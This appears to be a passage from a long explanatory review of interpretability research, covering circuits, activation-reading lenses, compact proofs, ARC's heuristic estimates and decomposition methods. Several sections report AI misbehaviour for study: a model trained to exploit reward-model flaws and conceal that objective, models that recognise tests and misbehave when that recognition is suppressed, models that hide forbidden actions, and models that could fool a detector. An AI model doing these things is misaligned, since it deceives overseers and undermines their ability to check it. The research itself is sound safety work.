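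Studies of language models in 2026 suggest that the problem persists in milder form. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if its performance stays within a chosen tolerance of the full model's across all the prompts for a task. It compares two faithful circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites work that found sparse, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task, including one in which no single connection was indispensable. It also tests every subset of particular groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

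Part of the explanation may be that models really compute the same thing in several ways, as they do when they recall facts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that models sometimes run more than one algorithm for a task at once, and that several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer in parallel. Each pathway might then look like a complete circuit when researchers remove the rest.

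A circuit can also reveal little about a task if it resembles the circuits for unrelated tasks or changes from example to example. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different examples and tasks in five models and finds both problems. Circuits made of large components, such as whole attention heads, stayed much the same across examples of a task, but unrelated tasks had similar circuits too. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task.

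A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the prompts used to find and test it. In a standard test, a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores, where higher is better, for circuits containing 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on two-person sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on sentences with extra filler text scored 0.33 on the plain two-person sentences, better than the circuit found on them.

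Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and an engineer can be content with any explanation that lets them predict and control a model's behaviour. This is reasonable as long as new prompts are similar to the tested ones. Two circuits that give the same outputs on every tested prompt can give different outputs on a new one, and then it matters which circuit matches the model's actual computation.

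### Reading activity as words

Newer methods skip the search for circuits and translate activations directly into text. The simplest, the logit lens, takes an activation from the middle of the model and applies the model's last step, which converts the final activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The output is often nonsense for early layers, because they represent information differently from the last one.

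In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers corrected for the difference with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If increasing the fifth number in an activation by 0.01 raises the eighth number in the final activation by 0.03, the corresponding entry is 3. They calculate this table for many positions in a thousand texts, including the effects on later words, and take the average J. For an activation h in the middle of the model, the lens then gives

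lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J · h)),

where norm rescales the numbers, U is the model's own table for converting activations into word scores, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

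To test a reading, the researchers swap the strengths of two words in an activation and leave everything perpendicular to them unchanged. If the two words are possible answers, a change in the answer is weak evidence, since the method selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The test is more convincing when the words name an intermediate step and the swap changes the model's conclusion. The researchers also suppressed all such directions at once. The model could still write fluently, but it performed poorly on more complex reasoning that it did not write down.

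The lens finds only concepts that have a single token (a word or piece of a word), and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey traced some of the noise to positions whose sensitivities corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group, and learns to ignore the groups that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* observed that a lens of this kind shows which variables a model is using but little about how it computes them.

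In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in whole paragraphs and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that descriptions are checked indirectly, through the rebuilt activation, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes and so nobody can mark a description right or wrong. The rebuilt activations explain 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

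A description can produce a good reconstruction and still be false, because the two copies could come to use phrases in ways that differ from their ordinary meaning. The researchers therefore looked for independent evidence. Earlier work with attribution graphs had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and rebuilt the activation from both versions. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's real one. The model wrote a line that suited the edit, often ending in "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time. This still supports the earlier finding, with a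 different method and a newer model.

An investigation of early versions of Opus 4.6 provided better evidence because it led to a finding that anyone with access to the training data could confirm. These versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internals suggested that it persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for a cause in the training data. They found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

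The descriptions also contain false details, such as the name of a king the text never mentions. They usually get the general subject right, and claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. More generally, whether AI-written explanations can be trusted depends on who checks them and how.

### An audit with a known answer

Most of these checks measure something related to whether an explanation is true, because nobody knows the true explanation. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to have an objective they had chosen. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The training texts described invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The finished model exploited these flaws,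 including some it had only read about, but did not readily admit its objective.

Four teams then investigated the model for worrying behaviour without knowing what its objective was. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and conversations designed to provoke the behaviour. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

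The game shows that people can uncover a hidden objective with these tools, but it doesn't show how much each tool contributed. The training data described the flaws in plain words, so much of their success could have come from a good text search. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage when they gave the same model to AI agents equipped with natural language autoencoders. These agents found the cause more effectively than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data. The Jacobian lens also showed the words "reward" and "bias" inside a model trained to exploit reward models in this way.

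Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons can also help auditors. They compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals and found neurons behind several planted behaviours. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, which testing only the models' answers would have missed.

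Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, since someone designed them and can describe them in a sentence. A game that uses a single model with a planted objective also cannot show how often auditors would report one in a model that has none. To measure that, organisers would have to include models with nothing planted in them, for the same reason that autoencoder studies need random networks.

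### Complete or practical understanding?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand all the pieces of a neural network. For years this was the main ambition of interpretability research. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up that goal to work directly on safety problems. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

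Their reasons came partly from their own work. They had spent much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders, but felt afterwards that they had learned little about whether autoencoders were useful. They learned more from practical tasks with a clear result. For example, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar text, but they mostly did not. They now want every project to have a proxy task, a measurable problem where success would be real evidence of progress towards safer AI.

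Their main example of success came from Anthropic. Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, because the model often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. This showed that the original result was misleading, and it did not require a complete account of the model.

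Anthropic's team announced its change of priorities a year later, and Lindsey gives two reasons why the need had become urgent. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. To monitor its deployed models, Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

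Critics of the pragmatic approach think it will select for the wrong research. One commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful, or would have got far if they had pursued only plans that promised results within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability research is expensive and has to compete on these tasks with methods that ignore the model's internals, so only the work that performs best will survive, even if it explains nothing.

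Others think researchers gave up on the ambitious programme too early. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if their positive and negative activity are counted separately, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

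Someone who knew what each neuron does would still need to understand the connections between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why this is hard even with a perfect list of features. All the features communicate through a shared channel with fewer dimensions than there are features, so some appear strongly connected even though they are never active together. The size of a connection therefore doesn't show whether it does anything. The same team had earlier seen many such unused connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

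A partial explanation of a model can show that it did something for a particular reason, which is often what an investigator or a monitor needs. But it can't show that the model has no hidden objective, because the objective may be in the part nobody has explained. Ruling one out would require a nearly complete explanation, or a mathematical guarantee that covers every input.

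## Can claims about a model's internals be proved?

Researchers have proved guarantees that cover every possible input to a neural network, but so far only for tiny networks with simple tasks. They used compact proofs, which avoid testing every input by drawing on an explanation of how the network works. A compact proof therefore also tests the explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical AI safety research group, funded the first of these proofs but doubts that guarantees will ever work for large models. ARC wants to estimate a model's behaviour from its weights instead of proving a bound on it.

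### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, describe the checker as a program V. It takes a network's weights θ and an explanation π, and returns a number that must satisfy

V(θ, π) ≤ the network's true accuracy

for every network and every explanation, even a false one. This is a soundness requirement, like the one for Lean's kernel. Without it, someone could submit the explanation "this network is always right" and get back a bound of 100%. A sound checker can use the explanation only to decide which calculations to do, so a wrong explanation may lead to a poor bound but never to a false one.

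Two very simple checkers are sound. One always returns 0, which takes no computation and is a correct but uninformative lower bound on any network's accuracy. The other ignores the explanation, runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, which usually takes an enormous amount of computation. Useful proofs give a tighter bound than the first and take less computation than the second. Researchers judge them by how much computation the check takes and how close the bound is to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the amount of computation as a measure of the explanation's simplicity and the closeness of the bound as a measure of its accuracy.

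Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) build each proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* from two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of a given type. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular network, which gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy. The record is far longer than the argument, so they measure the proof's length by the amount of computation the calculation takes. According to Wu and colleagues, a program could turn such a record into a formal proof automatically.

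### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head and was trained from a different random start. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, few enough to test them all. On average, the networks got 99.92% right.

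The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. For the sequence 3, 10, 12, 7, the 12 therefore gets about 92% of the attention and the 10 about 8%, so 12 becomes the answer. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

They turned this explanation, or parts of it, into 102 proof strategies. The table shows average results for some of them, with the counts of calculations and unexplained numbers rounded to the nearest power of two.

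| Strategy | Calculations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper treatment of attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. In the earlier sequence 3, 10, 12, 7, the 7 has to stay because the network computes its answer at the last position. If the network is right on 3, 3, 12, 7 and on 10, 10, 12, 7, then it is also right on the original sequence. The checker therefore needs only sequences with at most three different numbers, and there are at most 64³, or about 260,000, ways to choose those numbers. Brute force takes about four million times as much computation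 as this check, but the cubic proof gives a looser bound. The average network gets about 13,000 sequences wrong, while the proof rules out errors on all but about 790,000.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They use the finding that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its own size. The checker can then treat all the numbers well below the largest one as a group and assume that its most damaging member is always present. This saves work but lowers the bound, because the assumption is usually too pessimistic.

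### Why shorter proofs needed more understanding

The last column of the table shows how many numbers are still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof assumes that the network separates into a part that directs attention, a part that copies, and a direct path from the last number in the sequence to the output, which reduces the total to about 16,000.

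A proof must check cases one by one wherever nobody knows a pattern that covers them. For example, Gross and colleagues could not shorten the proof for the copying part, and they think this is partly because they do not understand how the network copies 64 different numbers using only 32 internal dimensions.

Understanding a model can also tighten a bound without making the check longer. Suppose a score has two parts, y and −y + z, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is either −1 or 1. The total is z, so it is never below −1. If we find the minimum of each part separately, we use y = 0 in the first part and y = 10 and z = −1 in the second, which gives a bound of −11. But if we know that the second part depends mostly on y, we can move its average over z, which is −y, into the first part. The parts are now 0 and z, and their minimums add up to −1. This averaging doubled the accuracy that the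 sub-cubic proof could guarantee.

The bounds also depended on how faithful the explanation was. Some proofs assumed that a single pattern accounts for the head's attention. At the same proof length, networks that fit this assumption better tended to get tighter bounds. Even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fit explained only about 41% of the variation, so the bound is only a rough measure of faithfulness.

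### Structureless noise

A trained network never matches its explanation exactly. In these networks, the main attention pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, and the rest looks like random noise. This noise seems to do little harm in practice, but a proof has to account for the most harm it could do.

Suppose a network adds up 100 errors of size 0.1 whose signs follow no pattern. The errors mostly cancel, and their total is usually around 1 in size. Unless we can rule out that all the signs agree, we have to allow for a total of 10, which is ten times the likely size. If each of the next three layers multiplies that ratio by ten, we have to allow for an error 10,000 times the likely one.

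Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to shorten the proof further. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Approximating the finished table with its main pattern introduced only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. Multiplying the matrices out avoids the problem, but they were trying to skip that computation. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up. If they are right, even excellent interpretability research would not remove this obstacle.

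### Comparing two explanations of the same networks

Wu and colleagues applied compact proofs to 100 networks they had trained on S₅, the group of the 120 rearrangements of five objects. Each network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. Researchers in two earlier studies had disagreed about which algorithm such networks use.

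Wu and colleagues found a structure that both studies had missed. In their main example, the network's neurons use five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and every rearrangement of the five objects also rearranges the points. Their checker works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the margin by which the idealised network's score for the right answer beats every other score. Because of the symmetry, the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so running the idealised network once is enough.
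3. For each pair, it calculates a limit on how much the real network could reduce this margin.
4. It counts the pairs for which the limit is smaller than the margin.

For example, if the margin is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the network must get that pair right.

The check took 0.75 seconds on average, while testing every pair took 2.20 seconds. For about half the networks the guaranteed accuracy was close to 100%, and for the others it was 0%. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks at 0% did deviate from the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the neurons it requires. A checker based on one of the earlier explanations, in which neurons respond to blocks of related rearrangements, gave 0% for all 100 networks.

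The earlier explanation had been tested with interventions, and the results had not counted against it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction, so the interventions were weak evidence for the explanation. But a bound of 0% is also weak evidence against an explanation. The earlier explanation does describe something real about the neurons, and someone might find a better way to turn it into a checker.

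### A language model with 33 million parameters

For each of these networks, researchers had to write a new proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general method. It starts from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The main example is TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model that writes simple stories and has about 33 million parameters (weights and similar trained numbers).

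The recipe goes through the model layer by layer. Let e be a limit on the difference between the real activations and the crosscoder's version at one layer, and let K be the most that the next layer can magnify a difference. The limit at the next layer is then

K × e + t,

where t is the new error at that layer, part of which comes from features interacting with each other. If K is 3 and t is 0.1 at every layer, to use invented values, the limit grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers. For the real model, the recipe gives a meaningful bound within a single layer of neurons but a vacuous one for the model as a whole.

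Better crosscoders could help with such proofs. When the researchers penalised interactions during training, the strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. A proof based on only the strongest feature therefore leaves out less of the input. But this covers only the layers of neurons, and the researchers have not yet fully worked out how to treat attention.

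### Estimates without guarantees

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in 2024 alongside the first compact proofs, argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Getting a tight bound requires proving that the parts of a network do not happen to interact in a harmful way, which means proving that there is no hidden structure. Such proofs are notoriously hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although it would be surprising if they were not.

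ARC proposes heuristic explanations instead of proofs. We assume there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, make the best guess on that basis, and revise it if someone finds more. For example, we would guess that a tenth of π's digits are zeros. We would expect the 100 errors in the earlier example to total around 1, rather than allowing for 10. ARC produced a heuristic explanation of the largest-of-four network that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

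The guess can be badly wrong if an important structure goes unnoticed, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. ARC expects that the explanation will have to develop alongside the model during training to account for backdoors.

### Surprise accounting

To measure how good a heuristic explanation is, ARC asks how surprising the network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation:

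total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both are measured in bits. If a yes-or-no check was equally likely to go either way, its result adds one bit. A good explanation has a low total, so it cannot simply list everything the network does.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each of which is true or false. There are 2⁸, or 256, possible inputs, and the circuit outputs "true" for all of them. ARC compares several explanations:

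- **No explanation.** Each of the 256 outputs could have been true or false, so the total is 256 bits.
- **The last gate is an OR.** An OR gate outputs "true" for three of its four possible inputs. Noticing that the gate is an OR costs 1 bit. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, so the total is about 107.
- **The two halves of the circuit are opposites.** The last gate combines two halves with the same layout. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, and the NOT gates are arranged so that the halves always disagree, just as "not a or not b" always disagrees with "a and b". Checking the NOT gates costs 15 bits, checking the AND and OR gates costs 7, and the last gate costs 1 as before. One half is always true, so no surprise remains and the total is 23 bits.

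The final explanation is also a proof. The explanation that mentions only the last gate removes more than half the surprise without being a proof. ARC knows there is nothing more to find because it built the circuit by making a random half and then adding its opposite.

In general, ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection, in bits, that went into training it. By this standard, a table of everything a network has memorised can be a good explanation if no shorter one exists.

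### Ten parameters, then 432

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, applies surprise accounting to small trained networks. One family is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest network in the family takes two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC worked out how to do this perfectly with two neurons. After the network reads the numbers p and q, the first neuron holds q − p and the second holds p − q, with negative values replaced by zero. The network then picks the position whose neuron holds the larger value. If p is 3 and q is 5, for example, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network picks the first position.

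The trained version has 10 parameters and does nearly the same thing, but two pairs of quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated that the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the parameters, 4 for some simple comparisons, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this full understanding.

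The next network ARC studied has 32 parameters, and the researchers think they more or less understand it. Despite substantial effort, they have not managed to understand one with 432 parameters and 16 neurons. They found that five of the neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest number with one position left out. Most of the other 11 remain unexplained, and the researchers could not use what they knew to make a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

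### Competing with random sampling

Since 2025 ARC has concentrated on a more practical test, described in its *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to estimate how often a network does something is to run it on random inputs and count. ARC wants methods that estimate the frequency from the weights, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

This would matter most for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions are all met, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, so we would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million inputs in total.

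*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that achieves ARC's goal for networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needs less than a hundredth of the calculations that sampling does. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise it. In June 2026 ARC announced a contest to improve such methods, with prizes of at least $100,000.

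The method does not yet work for trained networks. It assumes that activations nearly follow a bell curve and tracks only the simplest deviations, but training can make much more complicated deviations important. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Christiano thinks it very likely that all network behaviour has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that explanations are about as easy to find as the behaviour itself.

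ARC's explanations may be as large as the network and as hard for people to read. ARC also doesn't require the estimation method to check that an explanation is accurate. A false explanation can therefore make the estimate wrong, and people would have to trust the process that produced the explanation. A compact proof doesn't require that trust, because a false explanation can never raise the bound, whoever wrote it.

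### Guarantees for a region of inputs

Robustness verifiers also give guarantees, but only for a limited region of inputs at a time. For example, an engineer might prove that no slight change to the pixels of a correctly labeled photograph will alter the network's label. The verifier calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, then 2x − y is between 1 and 4. These ranges can be too wide. If the verifier treats the two terms in x − x as independent, it will place the result between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. The extra width builds up over many layers, much as structureless noise does in compact proofs.

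Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such a verifier to check interpretability tools. Researchers often study a language model through a more readable stand-in for part of it, such as a sparse autoencoder. Ladner and Althoff take a sentence and define a region of activations that includes versions of it with synonyms. They call the stand-in δ-equivalent to the model if each of its outputs stays within δ of the model's throughout the region. The verifier proves an upper limit on the smallest such δ, and a search for inputs where the outputs differ widely gives a lower limit.

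For an early layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, researchers proved that a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions stay within a distance of 1 of the real activations when words are replaced with synonyms. The synonyms change the real activations by about the same amount. In later layers, both the upper and lower limits on the error were higher, so the reconstructions do become less faithful there. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with the verifier's help cut the upper limit by about 90%. Even then, the researchers could guarantee only two or three of the 20 most active features would survive a rewording. This may be partly because GPT-2 is itself sensitive to wording, since its prediction of the next word changes for 21% of sentences when a single word is replaced with a synonym.

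They have also verified stand-ins in Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, but only one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, they propose something like modular review, in which the range of outputs they prove for each block would have to fit inside the region verified for the next block. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified region is still about five times too small.

A robustness guarantee covers every input in its region but no prompts outside it. A compact proof covers all inputs but may not rule out errors on many of them, and an average accuracy of 95% gives little assurance if a single failure could be a disaster. Neither method shows that a feature's label is right. A stand-in may also match the model closely yet have no separate feature for a dangerous behaviour, as Ladner and Althoff point out.

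### Guaranteed safe AI

Gross and colleagues cite a much more ambitious proposal as motivation for their work. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier must then provide a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

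One argument for proofs is that they can cover situations nobody has tried, while tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. Some models also already behave differently when they recognise a test. An AI could search for the proof and a small program could check it, as happens with Lean, so people would not have to trust the AI. Proofs could also be about a system's plans rather than its network's weights. The system could attach a proof to each plan it suggests, and a separate program could block every plan without a valid one.

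The main objection is that nobody can formally state what it means to be harmless. "Do no harm" is much harder to define than "return the largest of four numbers". An assistant's advice might hurt someone years later through other people's decisions. The specification would have to define which of these effects count, and the world model would have to predict them. If either is wrong, the result is a valid proof of the wrong theorem, as with a misstated conjecture in Lean. Mathematicians can test a definition by proving its expected consequences, but people can test a world model only against observations, which brings back some of the uncertainty the proof was meant to remove.

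Supporters can reply that a guarantee is useful even if it covers much less than harmlessness. Engineers can specify the maximum dose for an insulin pump exactly, and a proof that the pump never exceeds it would be valuable. This works for systems with narrow jobs, but a general assistant has no short list of things that can go wrong. A product can also meet its written requirements and still be dangerous, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

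Another reply is that the world model does not have to be certain, because someone could prove a limit on the chance of harm that holds for every world model consistent with the evidence. This is more cautious, but the limit weakens as the range of models grows, and all of them could leave out the same danger.

ARC suggests building a catastrophe detector instead of defining harm, perhaps from a team of AI systems that investigate whether a model's output is suspicious. ARC would then estimate how often the model causes a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. This gives researchers something they can calculate, but it treats any output the detector doesn't flag as harmless. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it.

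Even a perfect definition of harm would not yet make claims about a model's internals provable. Finding the second-largest number is an exactly defined task, but ARC still cannot explain how a network with 432 parameters does it. Proofs about a system's outputs are more promising and already work in mathematics. The Lean community could certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing anything about Claude's weights, because experts had already agreed on the formal statement. For a plan that affects people's lives, someone would first have to write such a statement.

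## Can the study of one large model be split among many teams?

ARC could not explain a network with 432 parameters, and a large language model has billions. If people ever explain such a model, many teams will have to share the work, as group theorists did when they classified the finite simple groups. Researchers are looking for parts of networks that teams could study separately, and they already share tools and test tasks. But nobody has combined separate teams' explanations into an account of a whole language model, and teams have found it hard even to check each other's results.

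### What a lemma offers and a circuit does not

Modular review works in mathematics because people can use a lemma without reading its proof. The lemma's conclusion holds whenever its stated conditions do.

Claims about a network's parts are less exact. A circuit usually matches the model only approximately, and only on text similar to what researchers used to find it. Circuits also share neurons, so one team's part may have a second function that the team never studied.

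*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows that a circuit found on one task can do poorly on another. A score near 1 means the circuit does a task about as well as the full model. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a circuit found on arithmetic scored 0.92 on arithmetic but 0.04 on the sentences about Mary and John. A circuit found on those sentences scored 1.06 on them and 0.15 on arithmetic. But a circuit of the same size, found on a mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 and 0.84 on them. One small circuit could therefore do both tasks, but two teams that each studied one task would not have found it.

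The simplest way to combine two circuits is to keep everything that appears in either. *CircuitTree* (2026) cites earlier work in which this largely preserved the performance of two GPT-2 circuits. It also finds that this method can fail because circuits interfere and dense ones dominate sparse ones. A method that adjusts for density merged 39 separately found circuits for vowels and consonants. The merged circuit could transcribe whole syllables, which none of the 39 had been selected to do. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that combining explanations of the 39 circuits would correctly explain the merged one.

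### Fifty parts, each right 99% of the time

Suppose 50 teams each explain one part of a model, and each explanation correctly predicts what its part does on 99% of inputs. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 explanations are right on a given input is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

The combined explanation therefore contains an error on about four inputs in ten. For the whole explanation to be right on 99% of inputs, each part would have to be right on about 99.98% of them.

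Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If all 50 explanations fail on the same 1% of inputs, such as text in a language nobody tested, the combined explanation is right 99% of the time, but every part of it is wrong on that 1%. If no two explanations fail on the same input, the failures cover 50 × 1% = 50% of inputs, and the combined explanation is right only half the time.

Some errors may also make no difference, because later parts of the model correct or ignore them. If this happens to half the errors, each part has an effective error rate of 0.5%, and the whole gives the right output about 78% of the time (0.995⁵⁰). But later parts can also magnify a small error. Self-correction also makes a model harder to study, because when researchers switch off one part, another may compensate, so the first looks unimportant.

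Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a standard for explanations that people could combine. Someone must be able to reconstruct what each part of the model computes from its explanation, to within a tolerance ε. If ε is zero, the reconstructed parts together reproduce the original model exactly. If ε is larger, each part can meet the standard while the errors still build up, so teams would have to agree on a tolerance that suits the whole model.

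Gauderis and colleagues also warn that if a model is divided badly, the teams' descriptions might not explain how it behaves, even if each team describes its part perfectly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists how to divide a network as an unsolved problem.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up a model's weights, whereas sparse autoencoders divide up its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the idea on toy models, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) extended it to slightly larger ones. In April 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues) applied a new version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

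A layer's weights form a table W that turns a list of numbers x into another list. The method writes W as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has two directions, v and u, and turns x into

(v · x)u.

The piece computes v · x, which measures how strongly x points along v, and multiplies u by the result. If v is (1, 0), u is (0, 2) and x is (3, 5), then v · x is 3 and the piece contributes (0, 6).

A second network predicts which pieces the model needs for each word of a text, and it is trained to select as few as possible. To prevent it from leaving out pieces that matter, an adversary searches for the most damaging way to remove the unselected pieces, wholly or in part and in any combination, and training aims to keep the model's output the same despite the removal.

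The words "in any combination" matter because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece raises the score of a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5. A weaker test that only removed both together would count them as unnecessary, since the score wouldn't change. The stricter test also removes each piece alone, which changes the score by 5, so it counts both as necessary.

The stricter test could also let teams combine their results. Without it, someone could invent a separate piece for every text in the training data, each reproducing the model's output on that text alone. This would amount to a lookup table and explain nothing. Suppose one team explains a text with one set of pieces, and a second team explains another text with a different set. If the pieces pass the stricter test, the model should give about the same output on each text as before when it runs on both sets together,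 even if neither team knows what the other found.

Bushnaq and colleagues ended up with about 10,000 active pieces, and the model used about 205 of them at each word. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. So the pieces capture a good deal of the model's behaviour but leave out much of what it learned later.

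The pieces were also less robust than the method requires. When the adversary took 20 steps to find a damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces, the predictions differed from the originals by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means identical. After 320 steps, they differed by 40.2. Perfect robustness may be the wrong goal, since a strong enough adversary can exploit random noise in pieces that the model barely uses. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough for separate explanations to be combined.

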